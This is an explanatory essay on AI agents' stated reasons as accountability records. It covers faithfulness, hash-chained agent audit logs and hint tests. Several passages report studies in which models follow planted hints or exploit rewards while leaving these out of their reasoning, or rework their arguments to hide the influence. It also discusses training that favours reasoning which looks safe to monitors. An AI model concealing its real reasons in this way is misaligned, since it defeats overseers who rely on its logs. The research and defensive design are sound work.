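# AI Agents' Stated Reasons as Permanent Accountability Records

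## Stated reasons, records and accountability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal someone has set. Agents answer customers, change software and move money, and they write out reasons for their actions as they work. Many people who build or regulate agents want companies to keep these written reasons in permanent logs, so that people can look up why something went wrong. For instance, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning alongside its inputs and actions, and that companies deploying agents protect those logs against tampering. It is unclear whether a stored reason is the agent's real reason, or whether storing it makes anyone accountable for the decision.

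A shop's customer-service agent might, for example, receive a request for a $400 refund, look up the order, open the customer's file and refuse. The agent logs that the request came after the 30-day limit, which is true. But the shop lets the agent make exceptions for requests that are only a little late, and the file contains an internal note in which an employee called the customer "difficult". Without the note, the agent might have paid. Nobody could guess this from the log entry. Making the log tamper-evident would not help, because that only reveals later changes, and the entry left out the note's possible influence from the start.

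### Four records of one refusal

Logging an agent's "reasoning" can mean logging any of four texts, and a manager looking into the refund would learn something different from each.

The raw chain of thought is the text that the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. For a refund request, it might say that the customer is a few days late, staff find her difficult and policy allows a refusal, so the request should be refused. It might also leave out the staff's note about her. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's thinking may end up in writing. On hard tasks, current models can only get through a long series of dependent steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is a much weaker guarantee. Deciding on a refund is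 an easy task, so one word in a file can change the decision without leaving any trace in the chain of thought.

The provider's summary is a shorter text given in place of the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, a separate model writes the summary and preserves the "key ideas". That model also determines whether an aside about a difficult customer counts as a key idea.

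If a manager asks the next morning why an agent refused a task, the model reads back over the conversation and writes a new explanation. It may not have access to its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its models before GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning from earlier turns by default. A model can also misdescribe how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) cites a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size alongside ordinary addition, but when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a different procedure.

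Software outside the model keeps the action log, which records each tool call with its inputs and outputs. The log would show that the agent opened the file, including the note, before it refused, but not whether the note affected the refusal. A manager with a few hundred such logs could investigate that by comparing late customers who had notes with those who had none.

The shop can see the action log because its own software creates it. What it can see of the model's reasoning depends on the supplier. Anthropic never provides the raw chain of thought. Its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it, and requests to make them write out their internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and returns a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers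 models up to Gemini 3.5, describes the same arrangement for its programming interface, although Google elsewhere tells developers that they can view the "full thinking process" in its testing tools, AI Studio and Vertex AI Studio. All three companies can return the reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can continue where it left off, but the shop cannot read this copy, however long it stores it.

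Other suppliers are more open. According to *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself in a field next to the answer. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can also log everything. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this for its own open models and says that its hosted models will not offer the feature "for the time being".

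### Faithful and legible

A stated reason is any text in which a model or a person says why an action happened. It is legible if a reader can follow it and finds it sensible, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. These qualities are separate: "After the 30-day limit" is legible, but if the note tipped the decision, it is at best half faithful because it leaves out the note.

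Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made much the same distinction. They called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

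If that is right, nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations are useful doesn't show that they are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

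What does work, at least in principle, is to change the case and watch the decision. Delete the note, run the same request again, and see whether the customer gets her money; researchers run a version of this test with planted hints. Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must leave out nothing that mattered. The refund reason meets the conditions of soundness and dependence. The policy really does exclude late requests, and a customer who wrote on day ten would have got her money. It fails on completeness. (Soundness is arguably a separate matter from faithfulness. An agent that logged "refused because staff dislike her" would be giving a terrible reason faithfully.)

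Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful explanation was a "unicorn" that nobody would ever find, and asked for ways to judge when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Six years later, researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task or model.

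### Someone to answer to

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the word "accountability" to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. Under his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A log can supply evidence to a forum, but even a million recorded refusals do not make the shop more accountable if no one with power over the shop reads them.

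It is also hard to say who the actor is. An agent can't pay a fine or lose its job. The employee who wrote the note, the manager who gave the agent access to the file, whoever drafted the exceptions policy, and the company that trained the model all had a part in the refusal. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. With so many parties involved, it is tempting to treat the model's one-sentence reason as the whole account.

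In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) come close to recommending that agents' stated reasons serve as accountability records. They treat the AI system as a "proxy actor" whose logged rationales people can audit without assuming that the system itself is to blame. They acknowledge the objection that rationales may be unfaithful, but reply that a forum judges the explanation it hears and cannot observe inner processes. They argue that even a rationale composed after the fact is useful because it reveals the model's priorities. Their experiments support part of this argument. They fine-tuned three small open models on rules of thumb that either followed or broke fairness norms, then gave them 100 dilemmas. Norm-breaking training shifted the models' default rationales from safety towards self-interest, so an auditor could trace a pattern of reasons back to the training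 data.

But they also found that the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, could suppress or bring out the same patterns. A log of rationales therefore partly reflects how the operator worded those instructions. Bovens also gives the forum more power than Nguyen and colleagues do, because his forum may question whether the information it receives is adequate, so a court given "30-day limit" as a reason could ask to see the file.

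### How training shapes what a model writes

Much of the worry about models' reasons comes from reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The model attempts a task many times, and a scorer rates each attempt. The scorer may be a person, a program that runs tests or another model that imitates human ratings. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the words in above-average attempts become more probable and the words in below-average attempts less so. If the model writes ten practice replies to a late refund request, for example, the scorer might give higher scores to the four that refuse politely and cite a rule. After thousands of such rounds, the model refuses politely and cites a rule, but nobody has checked why it refuses. The training strengthens whatever came before a high score, whether that was good judgement or a knack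 for pleasing the scorer.

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models by scoring only the final answer. Each update makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including the chain of thought, so training shapes the chain of thought only in so far as it helps the model reach an answer that scores well. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the activations, the numbers inside the network, which developers also don't supervise directly. Both may therefore contain things that training penalizes in the model's outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. This makes the raw chain of thought valuable as evidence. A frank remark about a difficult customer would lower the model's score if it appeared in the reply to the customer, but not if it appeared in the chain of thought. An explanation given on request is ordinary output, which training directly rewards for looking helpful and harmless. A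 shop that rents its model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can log all of that output, but mostly cannot read the raw chain of thought, which scoring has shaped least.

### Discipline or selection

People who favour permanent records of reasons predict that the records will improve decisions and expose bad ones. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes "decision journals" that hold an agent's reasoning traces together with its inputs, the policy conditions and any human overrides, for organisations to use in finding failures and keeping them from recurring. The Singapore Consensus includes the influence of retrieved information on decisions among the things to log, which would cover the note's influence on the agent. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies before it comes, so a manager who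 knew that an inspector would read the journals might never have let the agent see the notes. If the prediction is right, decisions should improve once the record exists, and reviewers should catch mistakes from the reasons that they would have missed from the actions alone.

The rival prediction is that a lasting record selects for reasons that pass review, so true reasons survive only when they happen to look good. This can happen without anyone lying. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. People explain themselves to teach or assign blame, but also to justify and persuade, and a lasting record gives them more to justify.

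Training can select for some kinds of reasoning over others, even when developers don't set out to score the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The same weights may produce both the thinking and the answer, so training pressure on the answer can also change the thinking. Human raters who see the thinking may let it affect their scores. Developers who read the thinking to find and fix faults in their training tasks might, over many training runs, end up favouring thinking that raises no alarm. The researchers also considered whether companies should show chains of thought to users, but made no recommendation because showing them could create pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. At the shop, selection could happen more simply. A complaint about the word "difficult" reaches the legal department, someone adds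 a line to the agent's instructions telling it to cite policy, and every refusal note kept after that cites the 30-day limit.

Both predictions can hold at once, and a log alone can't distinguish them, because the reasons in it start to look better either way. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the log, such as running the same request again without the note, or comparing refund rates for late customers with and without notes. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much effort each response takes. A company that expects a bad verdict can change its conduct or its account of that conduct, and changing the account is easier when the reviewer sees nothing else.

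## Hash-chained logs for AI agents

An investigator who reruns an agent's decision, or compares refund rates across a few hundred logs, has to trust that nobody has rewritten the logs. Programmers deal with this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record in the next one, so changing a record leaves a visible mismatch. The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey published a log design of this kind in 1999, and during 2026 several groups adapted the idea to AI agents.

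*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), submitted to the IETF in February, proposes a rival format. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group on auditing agents, and listed the Birkholz format, but not Sharif's, as a relevant solution. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) have since put forward their own draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*.

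### What a record contains

Every record in Sharif's format must have twelve fields. If the shop from the previous section used the format, its agent's refusal might look like this:

| Field | Contents for the refund refusal |
|---|---|
| record_id | a random identifier for this record |
| timestamp | when the agent refused |
| agent_id | the identifier of the shop's agent |
| agent_version | 2.1.0 |
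| session_id | an identifier that all records of this session share |
| action_type | "decision" |
| action_detail | "reject", with room for optional details |
| outcome | "denied" |
| trust_level | "L2" on a scale from L0 to L4, meaning that an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity |
| record_phase | "pre_execution", meaning that the software wrote the record before the decision took effect |
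| parent_record_id | the identifier of the previous record |
| prev_hash | the fingerprint of the previous record |

None of these fields holds the agent's reasoning. A decision record can optionally include a fingerprint of the chain of thought, but not the text itself. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records for privacy reasons, so anyone who wants to keep them needs a separate storage system. The log can also record the policy the agent applied, the number of alternatives it considered and its confidence. In Sharif's sample log of a £500 payment, the confidence is 0.97. The draft does not define how to calculate this number, so it could simply be something the model wrote.

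Nobody can read the reasoning from its fingerprint, but if someone later produces the text, anyone can check that it is the original. If the supplier withholds the raw chain of thought, the fingerprint would usually cover only a summary, though the shop could also fingerprint the encrypted reasoning. If a court then got the supplier to decrypt it, the fingerprint would show that nobody had swapped the encrypted copy.

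A fingerprint, or hash, protects the content's privacy less than it seems to. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the content, but someone can guess the content and test the guess. If the agent picks from a dozen stock sentences, an employee can fingerprint all twelve and see which one matches.

### How the chain works

The fingerprints come from a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

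To build a chain, the software hashes each record together with the hash of the one before:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)`

In Sharif's format, each record contains the hash of the complete previous record, including the hash stored in it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier record. The software puts each record into a fixed layout before hashing it, because a stray space or a different order of fields would change the hash.

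Suppose the refund session has six records:

1. The session starts.
2. The agent looks up the order.
3. The agent opens the customer's file.
4. The agent refuses the refund.
5. The agent replies to the customer.
6. The session ends.

The customer complains, and an employee changes "denied" to "escalated" in record 4 to make it look as if the agent had passed the case to a human. An auditor's software recomputes the hash of record 4, finds that it no longer matches the copy in record 5, and flags the log as tampered with. The timestamps and identifiers are still in order, so checking only those would not have exposed the change.

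The employee can cover this up by putting the new hash into record 5. That changes record 5's own hash, so the employee also has to update the copy in record 6 and recompute record 6's session hash, which combines the hashes of the whole session. All the hashes then match again. Going by Sharif's benchmarks of about 0.11 milliseconds to prepare and hash a record, this takes a computer less than a millisecond. A hash chain on its own therefore only protects against people who can't rewrite the rest of the log.

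Digital signatures make the cover-up harder. The recording software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can't sign the altered records, but the shop's management may well have the key.

Anchoring deals with that case. The shop sends the session hash to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service, or publishes it on a blockchain. If anyone rewrites the log later, the recomputed session hash will differ from the outside copy. Here is how the three checks turn out as the employee gets more thorough:

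| What happens | Do the hashes match? | Are the signatures valid? | Does the recomputed session hash match the outside copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee changes one word in record 4 | No | No | No |
| The employee also recomputes the later hashes | Yes | No | No |
| The employee also has the signing key | Yes | Yes | No |
| The employee does all this before the shop anchors the session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
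| Nobody changes anything, but the agent's reason was false from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reasoning text needs its own check because it sits in the second storage system. If someone edits "difficult" out of the stored chain of thought, every link in the log stays intact. A reviewer can detect the edit only by checking the stored text against the optional fingerprint of the reasoning, if the log contains one.

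### Proving one record among a million

The customer's lawyer may want proof that the refusal is in the anchored log, while the shop doesn't want to hand over everyone else's records. A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, called the root, is left. The shop only has to anchor the root.

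With eight records, the lawyer needs the refund record and three hashes: those of the neighbouring record, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the tree. The lawyer's software hashes the refund record, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the anchored root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, proving one record among about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

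*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees, which Sharif's format does not use. The system builds a tree for each batch of 100 events, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash, and publishes the result on a blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch's hash no longer matches.

They tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten places. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last event because no later record held that event's hash. Adding the Merkle trees caught those changes too. The researchers also tried a fork, in which a company keeps two versions of its log and shows each to a different audience. Each version is internally consistent, so the chain and the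 trees caught none of the forks. Comparing the logs with the published hashes exposed all of them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think hash chains and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits, without a blockchain. They think a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides already trust it, and they recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

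### What the protection costs

Overhead is a weak objection to these logs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also measured the overhead of their own tool, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before letting it run and then signs a record of the call. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how long it takes to make sure a record survives a crash.

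| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | hashing and signing one record | about 2 ms |
| Sharif | getting a timestamp from an outside service | 50–200 ms |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | recording one event with all layers | about 0.05 ms and 512 bytes, against 0.02 ms and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | publishing the hashes for 100,000 events | $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, $6,885 on Ethereum itself |
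| Nian and colleagues | policy check, network trip and signed record | 8.3 ms |
| Beshane | signed record that a crash could still erase | 0.14 ms |
| Beshane | signed record that the computer has saved to disk | 16 ms |

The times for Nian, Bindschaedler and Beshane are medians, and the rows cover different work on different machines, so the times don't show which design is fastest. But Nian and colleagues report that a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a customer waiting for an answer about a refund wouldn't notice any of these delays.

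The choice is harder for very busy systems. In Beshane's test, waiting for the disk cut throughput from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. A company can avoid the wait by letting the agent act first and saving the record afterwards, but a crash between the two steps then leaves an action with no record.

### An intact record can be false

Once the shop has anchored its log, an auditor can verify the contents and order of the records at that point and confirm that nobody has changed or deleted any since. Anchoring doesn't prove that the records were true or that they covered everything the agent did.

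Bindschaedler and colleagues say outright that they do not aim for a complete log. If an action bypasses the recording software, the log does not record it, and the hashes still match. They also warn that once an attacker controls the computer, nobody can trust the new entries it writes. Beshane makes a similar point about signatures, which prove that someone with the key signed a statement but not that the model did what the statement describes.

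Sharif's sample log contains an example. Its second record, which covers a check of the payment against sanctions lists, is labeled as written before the check ran. Yet it gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. This is presumably a mistake in the illustration. But none of the draft's verification steps would catch it, even though Sharif added the label after the first version to stop companies from passing off later records as proof of an earlier check.

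Sharif's main safeguard against false entries is to have separate software write the log. For agents at trust level L2 and above, the draft recommends a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and records what passes through. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may hold for the agent's own interests, but the gateway usually belongs to the shop, and the shop does have an incentive. (An appendix to the draft suggests letting a compliance team or an outside auditor run the permanent copy, which would help.)

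Even a gateway that logs accurately provides much more reliable evidence of an agent's actions than of its reasons. It can confirm that the agent opened the customer's file because it records that action directly. If the agent writes that it refused because of the 30-day limit, the gateway can only copy that explanation into the log, without confirming that the limit was the reason.

### Logging actions or logging reasons

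Several designs leave out the model's reasons. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the chain of thought because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by supplier contracts that forbid customers to log it. The "intent" field in their records contains only the tool call that the model proposed.

Nian and colleagues start from the questions an auditor has to answer: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An auditor can answer these without the agent's account of itself, but only if the log has the right fields. If a rule requires a human to approve refunds over $300 and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many records there are.

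Their approach suggests that the shop could forbid the agent to open staff notes before deciding on a refund. An auditor could check this rule because the gateway records whether the agent opened the file. The auditor couldn't check a rule that staff notes must not influence refunds, because an action log doesn't record influence. The drawback is that the agent would also miss notes it had good reason to read, such as a warning about fraud.

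The hash-chained log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) records people's reasons rather than an agent's. It covers a model's whole life, from training to deployment, and includes a written rationale whenever someone approves a step or waives a control. At the shop, it would record which manager let the agent read customer files, along with the manager's justification. People can misstate their reasons too, but a forum can at least question the manager and impose consequences. Ojewale and colleagues caution that their log shows the order of events, not their causes. They also leave open whether people behave differently when they know there is an audit trail, and suggest field experiments to find out.

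Other proposals would also log the model's reasoning. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log how an agent broke its goal into steps and which plans it rejected, so that investigators can reconstruct its decisions. They also acknowledge research showing that reasoning traces do not always match a model's actual reasoning, but they don't say how an investigator should tell when a trace is inaccurate.

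Birkholz and colleagues give reasoning its own type of log entry. They also warn that an agent's visible chain of thought may differ from the reasoning behind its actions, and they want operators to look for inconsistencies between the two. This would catch an agent that claims to need only the order details and then opens the customer's file, but not the refund agent, whose stated reason fits its action.

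Companies that can get an agent's chain of thought still have a reason to keep it, because it may contain a frank remark about the customer that an action log would never record. Such a remark is good evidence against the agent, but finding none is poor evidence that the agent behaved well.

### A record as a legal shield

In *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, an article published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Steve Tidwell proposes that companies keep an "immutable record of agentic intent" for highly autonomous agents. Tidwell, a threat management director in the aerospace and defence industry, states that this would give companies a "legal safe harbor", meaning protection from liability for those who meet certain conditions. The article cites no statute or court case that grants such protection.

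For each important decision, the record would contain the policy the agent cited as its main reason, the top three alternatives it discarded, its confidence, and a hash of every outside file it had read in the previous ten minutes. The company would send all this to storage that can't be overwritten. The proposal includes no test of whether the cited policy drove the decision.

Two shops' agents both refuse a late refund because a staff note calls the customer difficult. One agent logs the 30-day limit as its reason, and the other logs the staff's opinion of the customer. If keeping the record is enough for protection, both shops are protected, including the one whose log shows that it treated the customer unfairly. A legislature seems unlikely to agree to that. If the logged reason must also be acceptable, only the first shop is protected, because its agent left out the real reason.

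The proposal could make this worse by suspending any agent whose "current logic" strays more than 15 percent from its past pattern. The article doesn't explain how to measure this, but an agent that always cites the 30-day limit would presumably never stray, while one that mentioned a staff note for the first time might. Companies would also open the records only for formal investigations or regulatory audits, so nobody could routinely compare customers who had notes with those who didn't.

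Tidwell's proposal addresses a real problem, since a detailed log can be used against the company that keeps it. Without some protection, a cautious lawyer might advise the shop to log as little as possible. The file hashes are also useful because they could prove that the agent had the note in its input.

A better safe harbour would protect companies that let an outsider rerun a sample of their decisions with details such as the note removed. To allow this, the shop would have to keep the full inputs, the agent's instructions and the exact model version. Sharif's format makes the model version optional and stores only hashes of the inputs, so the shop would need to keep the originals elsewhere. Its supplier would also have to still offer the same model at the time of the test.

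## Hint tests of whether stated reasons name the real causes

An outsider who reruns the shop's refund decision without the staff note is doing a small version of a test that AI researchers have run many thousands of times with exam questions. The researchers plant a hint, check whether the model's answer moves towards it, and read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) started this line of work by showing that a planted hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

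### How a hint test works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. She asks again with a hint added, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model still answers B or switches to D, she drops the question, because nothing suggests that the hint worked. If it switches to C, she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

Suppose she has 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the result is:

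`mention rate = 50 / 200 = 25%`

Researchers usually call this figure the model's faithfulness, but it is a narrower measure, because reasoning can mention the professor and still misdescribe everything else.

Some of the 200 switches may also have happened by chance, because models are partly random. A model has no reason to mention a hint that didn't affect its answer, so counting these switches makes the mention rate too low. If another 80 answers moved to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, chance produces about 40 moves per option. About 40 of the 200 switches were then probably due to chance too. That leaves about 160 switches caused by the hint, and the mention rate rises to 50/160, or 31%.

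This correction assumes that random changes spread evenly over the options. The evaluation organisation METR objects in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model may have ruled out some options and be switching among the rest. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, an uncorrected test would have counted all 16 as unstated use of the hint.

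### Anthropic's 2025 study

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given a particular answer before, a visual pattern that marked an option, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed it, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer was A.

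Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's did 39% of the time. For the more worrying group of hints, which included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, so someone reading R1's reasoning would have missed about four in five of these hints.

Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. They also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

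The researchers thought training on difficult tasks might help, because a model that relies more on its written reasoning might put more of what matters into it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems and scored only the outcome. Mention rates at first rose from their starting levels by 63% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training didn't change them.

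In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it argued for the wrong answer instead. For example, a model might argue at length that fish increases cancer risk when a hint pointed to fish as the answer out of four options. An auditor reading a log of such reasoning would find arguments for the wrong answers but little sign that the model had learned to follow hints.

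The researchers acknowledge that exam questions with planted answers are very different from refund decisions, and that their questions were easy enough for a model to use the hint without writing anything down. METR also found that small changes to how the hints appeared affected how often models mentioned them.

### Results from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models, nearly all of them open-weight. The test used 498 questions and produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint openly. The average mention rate was 69.7%, much higher than in Anthropic's study, but the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The kind of hint also mattered:

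| Hint | Mention rate across the 12 models |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The visual hint changed too few answers to include. The models mentioned social pressure least and rule-breaking most. A staff note calling a customer difficult is a colleague's opinion, so it probably belongs near the top of the table.

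DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more as a mention. The choice of judge can change the rate a lot. When Young searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, the rate for the professor hint went from 53.9% to 97.3%. Because the rate depends on the model, the wording of the hint and the judge, a company can't look up its model's mention rate and apply it to its own logs.

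More recent models still follow simple hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, then corrected for chance by subtracting how often it picked the same option when there was no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the researchers presumably judged OpenAI's summary of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint. But a shop that pays to use the model would have the same kind of summary in its log.

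They also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After it was trained on example answers, the model would often work out the right answer, notice that the planted one differed, and write that it was giving in. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, it followed hints less often but hid them more. It tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer and then present the result as its own. This is only one family of models, but it is the kind of change people worry about when they say that training selects for reasons that read well.

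### Hints that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent finds a staff note by opening a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns the user's political leaning from either the user's message or a tool's output, with identical wording in both. The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

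The reasoning had to state that the model was tailoring its answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the information came from a tool, and also when it was raw material. Across all cases, silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with user messages. The refund agent's note comes from a tool, so an auditor should expect its influence to go unrecorded more often than the exam results suggest.

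Asking for better reasons didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and say how it shaped the answer, the gap in openness between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about what the user had told them. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. It also didn't generally make them leave influences out of their reasoning, a risk Korbak and colleagues had raised. But a sentence in a prompt puts much less pressure on models than years of keeping and reviewing logs would.

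### Reasoning that mentions what the answer omits

A company may be able to log the chain of thought, or only the answer and whatever explanation comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the data from the 12 models and searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The 10,506 cases in which a model ended up with the hinted wrong answer divide as follows:

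| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of the cases, while someone reading the reasoning would have found it in almost nine out of ten. The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a keyword in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers, while most of the mentions in Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning also appeared in its answers.

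The true gap is probably smaller than this. The keywords include "consistent" for the earlier-answer hint and "source" for the metadata hint, and both words are common in long scientific reasoning. Keywords appeared in the reasoning for over 72% of the earlier-answer cases, while the judge in the first study found that only 35.5% openly relied on that hint. Some answers may also have been too short to give any reason, since the prompt asked for exactly one option.

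Even so, the direction is clear, and it is what one would expect from training that scores only the answer. A company that can get the raw chain of thought should log it rather than the agent's explanation to the customer. Young worked with reasoning that the models returned, so a company that gets only a provider's summary can't tell from these results how many of the mentions the summary would include.

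### Removing or corrupting the steps

Hint tests check whether a model's stated reasons omit a cause of its answer, while other tests check whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and ignored it for others.

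Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did something similar with 16 models and up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and called the share of deletions that changed the answer the "necessity" of the steps. They also showed the model each sentence alone. The share that was enough to recover the answer is the "sufficiency", and the two combine into one score:

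`score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)`

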